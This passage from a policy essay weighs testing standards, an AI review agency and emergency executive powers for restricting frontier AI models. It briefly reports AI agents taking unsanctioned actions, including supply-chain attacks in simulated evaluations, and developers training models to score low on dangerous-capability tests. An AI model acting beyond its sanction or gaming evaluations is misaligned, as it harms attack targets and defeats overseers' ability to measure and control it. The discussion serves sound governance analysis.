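Tests have also found behaviour they were not designed to measure. AISI discovered agents taking unsanctioned action during a routine cyber evaluation. In September it published a new evaluation of unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software the target relies on. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra made such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A standard written that spring would probably not have included this evaluation.

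Legislators could add a clause covering "any other serious risk". Officials could then act against a model that forges signatures, but they would again have to decide case by case which risks are serious.

### Objections and replies

A model's danger depends on who uses it. A hospital and a foreign intelligence service can do very different things with the same model, but its test score is the same for both. Export law accounts for this difference. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the government's case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern.

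But a general rule can take account of who the users are. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Data centres have to investigate who owns their customers. A similar rule for models could combine a capability threshold with a published list of restricted users. Checking individuals would be harder, although HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has changed its privacy policy so that it can collect citizenship and nationality data.

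No list will cover a customer whom officials begin to suspect only after it has gained access. Officials would still need a power to act against that customer, but they could use that power without taking the model away from everyone else.

**Some evidence is too secret for a public test.** An intelligence agency may learn that a foreign government has a working jailbreak for a model, and using it in a test could reveal how the agency found it. If a public test were required, officials would have to choose between protecting the source and restricting the model. A judge or a cleared outside assessor, perhaps from one of the research centres that the Federation of American Scientists recommends, could instead examine the evidence in private. The developer should still get an unclassified summary. This is a weaker safeguard than full disclosure because the developer cannot easily rebut evidence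 it has not seen, but someone outside the agency would check that evidence.

**Standards take too long.** BIS formally removed the rule on model weights only in November 2026, 18 months after announcing that it would (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). Congress is also slow. In September, Representative Obernolte called it "a frustratingly slow process" because none of the AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

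However, agencies can issue general rules quickly. The November chip rule took effect on the day it was published, and BIS took comments for 60 days afterwards. A testing agency could introduce new tasks the same way, as long as Congress had already settled the remedies and appeals. But a faulty test would bind companies until the agency corrected it.

**Companies will train their models to score low on the test.** A developer could do this without making its model much safer. Testers could look for this by comparing results on old tasks with results on new ones of similar difficulty. If a model solved 8 of 40 old network tasks and 24 of 40 new ones, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. This check would not cover attacks that the testers had not thought of.

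Companies adapt to discretionary decisions too, by building relationships with officials. Rasser complains that outcomes now depend on "which chief executive has which secretary's cell phone number". Even an imperfect test produces some evidence about a model, which this kind of lobbying does not.

**A measurement standard would not reach foreign models with public weights.** In mid-2026, Chinese models handled about 61% of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. In July, the Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 at the top of a major coding leaderboard. If a Chinese developer publishes a model as dangerous as a restricted American one, the restriction may only send customers to the Chinese model.

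An order against a single American company has the same weakness. With a standard, testers can at least tell when the restriction has stopped protecting anyone, because they can download the foreign model and run the same test. But if the threshold then rises to match that model, the least cautious developer in the world sets it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work after publication if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. The November rule tries to do this for future models by limiting access to the chips that developers need to train them. None of these measures can recall published weights, so the main protection against models already in circulation is to fix the weaknesses they can exploit.

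### Rasser's review agency

Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, wants Congress to create an AI security review agency with its own legal powers. The agency would build on the Commerce Department's testing centre. It would have 30 days to review a frontier model before release, with outside validation and written findings. After a credible report of an acute threat, it could carry out the 72-hour review and impose a temporary remedy.

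The government would have the burden of proof. A restriction could continue only with an independently validated finding and a written determination, and it would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines. Courts could review the decision. Rasser thinks restrictions would also be easier to defend in court if Congress had clearly authorised them. Legion had invoked the major questions doctrine, which requires agencies to have clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance.

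Developers spend months testing a frontier model, but Rasser argues that 72 hours could be enough because the agency would only be checking a specific claim against results it already had. This seems plausible for the Amazon report, where testers could run known prompts on known models. It seems much less plausible for the signature-forging model, because the agency would have no earlier results for comparison.

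Rasser also argues that the present system is already a form of capture, because a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary set the June shutdown in motion. To protect the agency, he proposes:

- fixed, staggered terms for its leaders
- published unclassified findings
- rules on conflicts of interest and on moving between the agency and industry
- several competing evaluators
- funding from Congress instead of industry fees
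- reviews by the GAO, and an expiry date unless Congress renews the agency

Rasser says such an agency would carry strictly less risk of capture than the present system. That is too confident, because companies could lobby a permanent agency every day, and developers might choose its most lenient evaluators, though the agency could reduce the latter risk by assigning evaluators itself. Published findings would also make favouritism easier to detect than it was in June, when neither side could point to an official result.

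Funding could be a bigger problem. Rasser says the existing centre has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. He cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that a properly equipped centre would cost about $84 million a year. If Congress made review compulsory without providing that money, developers would wait longer or testers would do less testing.

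Even opponents of licensing objected to the June export order. Out of Control's *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?* opposes a licensing agency for frontier models but considers the path set by the order far worse. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, said the episode strengthened the case for a framework from Congress. Neither position implies support for Rasser's compulsory review, but both favour more predictable rules.

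### Mutual recognition

Rasser wants allied governments to recognise each other's security evaluations, so that developers don't have to repeat the same test in every country. Common test standards would come next, and coordinated export controls much later. He would start with the ten-member International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and add India, Israel, the Netherlands and Taiwan.

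Allies would gain information about American models they already use, which many of them lack the computing power and cleared staff to test alone. They also have reasons for doubt. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that in early June the EU negotiated access to Mythos 5 for ENISA, its cybersecurity agency. Within days, the United States imposed the export order. At the G7 summit that month, President Macron of France warned about the damage if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the American approach volatile and says it undercuts global safety and governance.

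Governments could run into trouble if they recognise each other's evaluations before agreeing on common tests. The American and British institutes matched GLM-5.2 to different versions of Claude Opus because they used different tasks. Governments could start by recognising only each other's measurements, while each country draws its own conclusions. For example, the United States could accept a British result of 6 successful runs out of 10 without accepting a British decision that the model was safe.

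Recognition would do little for allies if Washington could still cut off access to a model without explanation after both governments had tested it. The agreement would also need to cover emergencies, at least by committing Washington to notify allied governments and share the evidence with their cleared testers.

### The case for executive discretion

The best argument for leaving these decisions to the executive is that a mistaken suspension can end tomorrow, while a successful attack may be impossible to undo. Suppose a suspension costs users $50 million a day, and a dangerous jailbreak would cause $5 billion of expected harm a day. If p is the probability that the danger is real, suspending the model is worthwhile when:

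p × $5 billion > $50 million

The suspension is therefore justified if p is above 1%. Officials with a credible report from Amazon could reasonably have thought it was, and they might have had good reason to act before anyone could complete a 40-program test.

Discretion lets officials consider together evidence that a fixed test separates, such as a model's abilities, a suspicious customer and a secret report about a foreign government. It also lets them change course quickly. Lutnick restored selected organisations' access to Mythos 5 after two weeks. He also obtained the commitments from Anthropic listed in Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire not peace treaty*, which he could not have bargained for under a standard. HSF Kramer concludes that companies may get faster results by cooperating with officials than by suing them.

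S&P Global reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He has a point, because an adversary can learn from a detailed rule what officials look for, and the rule can discourage officials from acting on anything else.

But officials who use the expected-harm calculation to justify a quick suspension must also keep reviewing the evidence. If testing reduces the probability p from 1% to 0.1%, the expected harm falls to $5 million a day, and the $50 million suspension should end. An official can justify suspending almost any capable model by setting a high enough figure for the possible harm, so someone else has to check both that figure and the probability. The need for speed justifies letting the executive act first, but not withholding the reasons or leaving the order without an end date.

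The June settlement did not give Anthropic lasting certainty either. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that Lutnick reserved the right to impose the licence requirement again if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. The first condition could cover almost any new concern. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* quotes Juan Londoño, a Cato analyst, who warned that officials might use their role in choosing early partners against companies in conflict with the administration.

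### A standard with a short emergency power

A hybrid would use the standard for most cases and leave the executive a limited power for the others. One workable version combines Rasser's deadlines with an early court hearing:

| | Ordinary case | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A score above the published threshold | Credible evidence of severe harm that the standard does not cover or that cannot wait for its test |
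| Decision-maker | Testing agency | A named senior official, with written reasons |
| Measure | Remedy set in advance for that result | The narrowest restriction likely to contain the danger |
| Time limit | Until the developer meets stated conditions | Independent check within 72 hours; ends after 30 days without a validated finding |
| Review | Appeal on the evidence | Hearing before a judge within a week, with classified evidence if necessary |

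The one-week hearing matters because the Anthropic order lasted less than three weeks. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order that short could end before a judge examined the evidence.

Officials might come to prefer the emergency power, since writing a letter is easier than running a good test. Congress could discourage this by barring them from renewing an order on the same evidence and requiring them to report how often they use the power. It could also require the testing agency to write a test for the new danger within, say, 90 days, so that the next model with the same ability would go through the ordinary process.

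Congress would also have to stop officials from bypassing these limits with another export letter, which the FRONTIER Act tries to prevent. A hybrid should allow export rules about particular customers, but it should not let officials restrict a model for everyone because they suspect one customer.

An order that expires automatically could end before the tests are finished, either because the developer delayed them until the 30 days ran out or because the agency lacked the staff. A judge could allow one extension if the government showed that the danger was still credible and explained what testing remained. Any delay the developer caused should not count toward the time limit.

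For the signature-forging model, an official would first order the developer to block requests for that kind of cryptographic work. If the block proved unreliable, the official could limit the model to vetted users. Within 72 hours, independent testers would create fresh keys and check whether the model could forge signatures with them. The restriction would end if the model failed. If it succeeded, the agency would state in writing what had to happen before general access returned, such as the banks replacing the vulnerable signature system. If the model's weights were already public, the order would achieve little, and the testers could help most by telling the banks how quickly they needed to replace the system.
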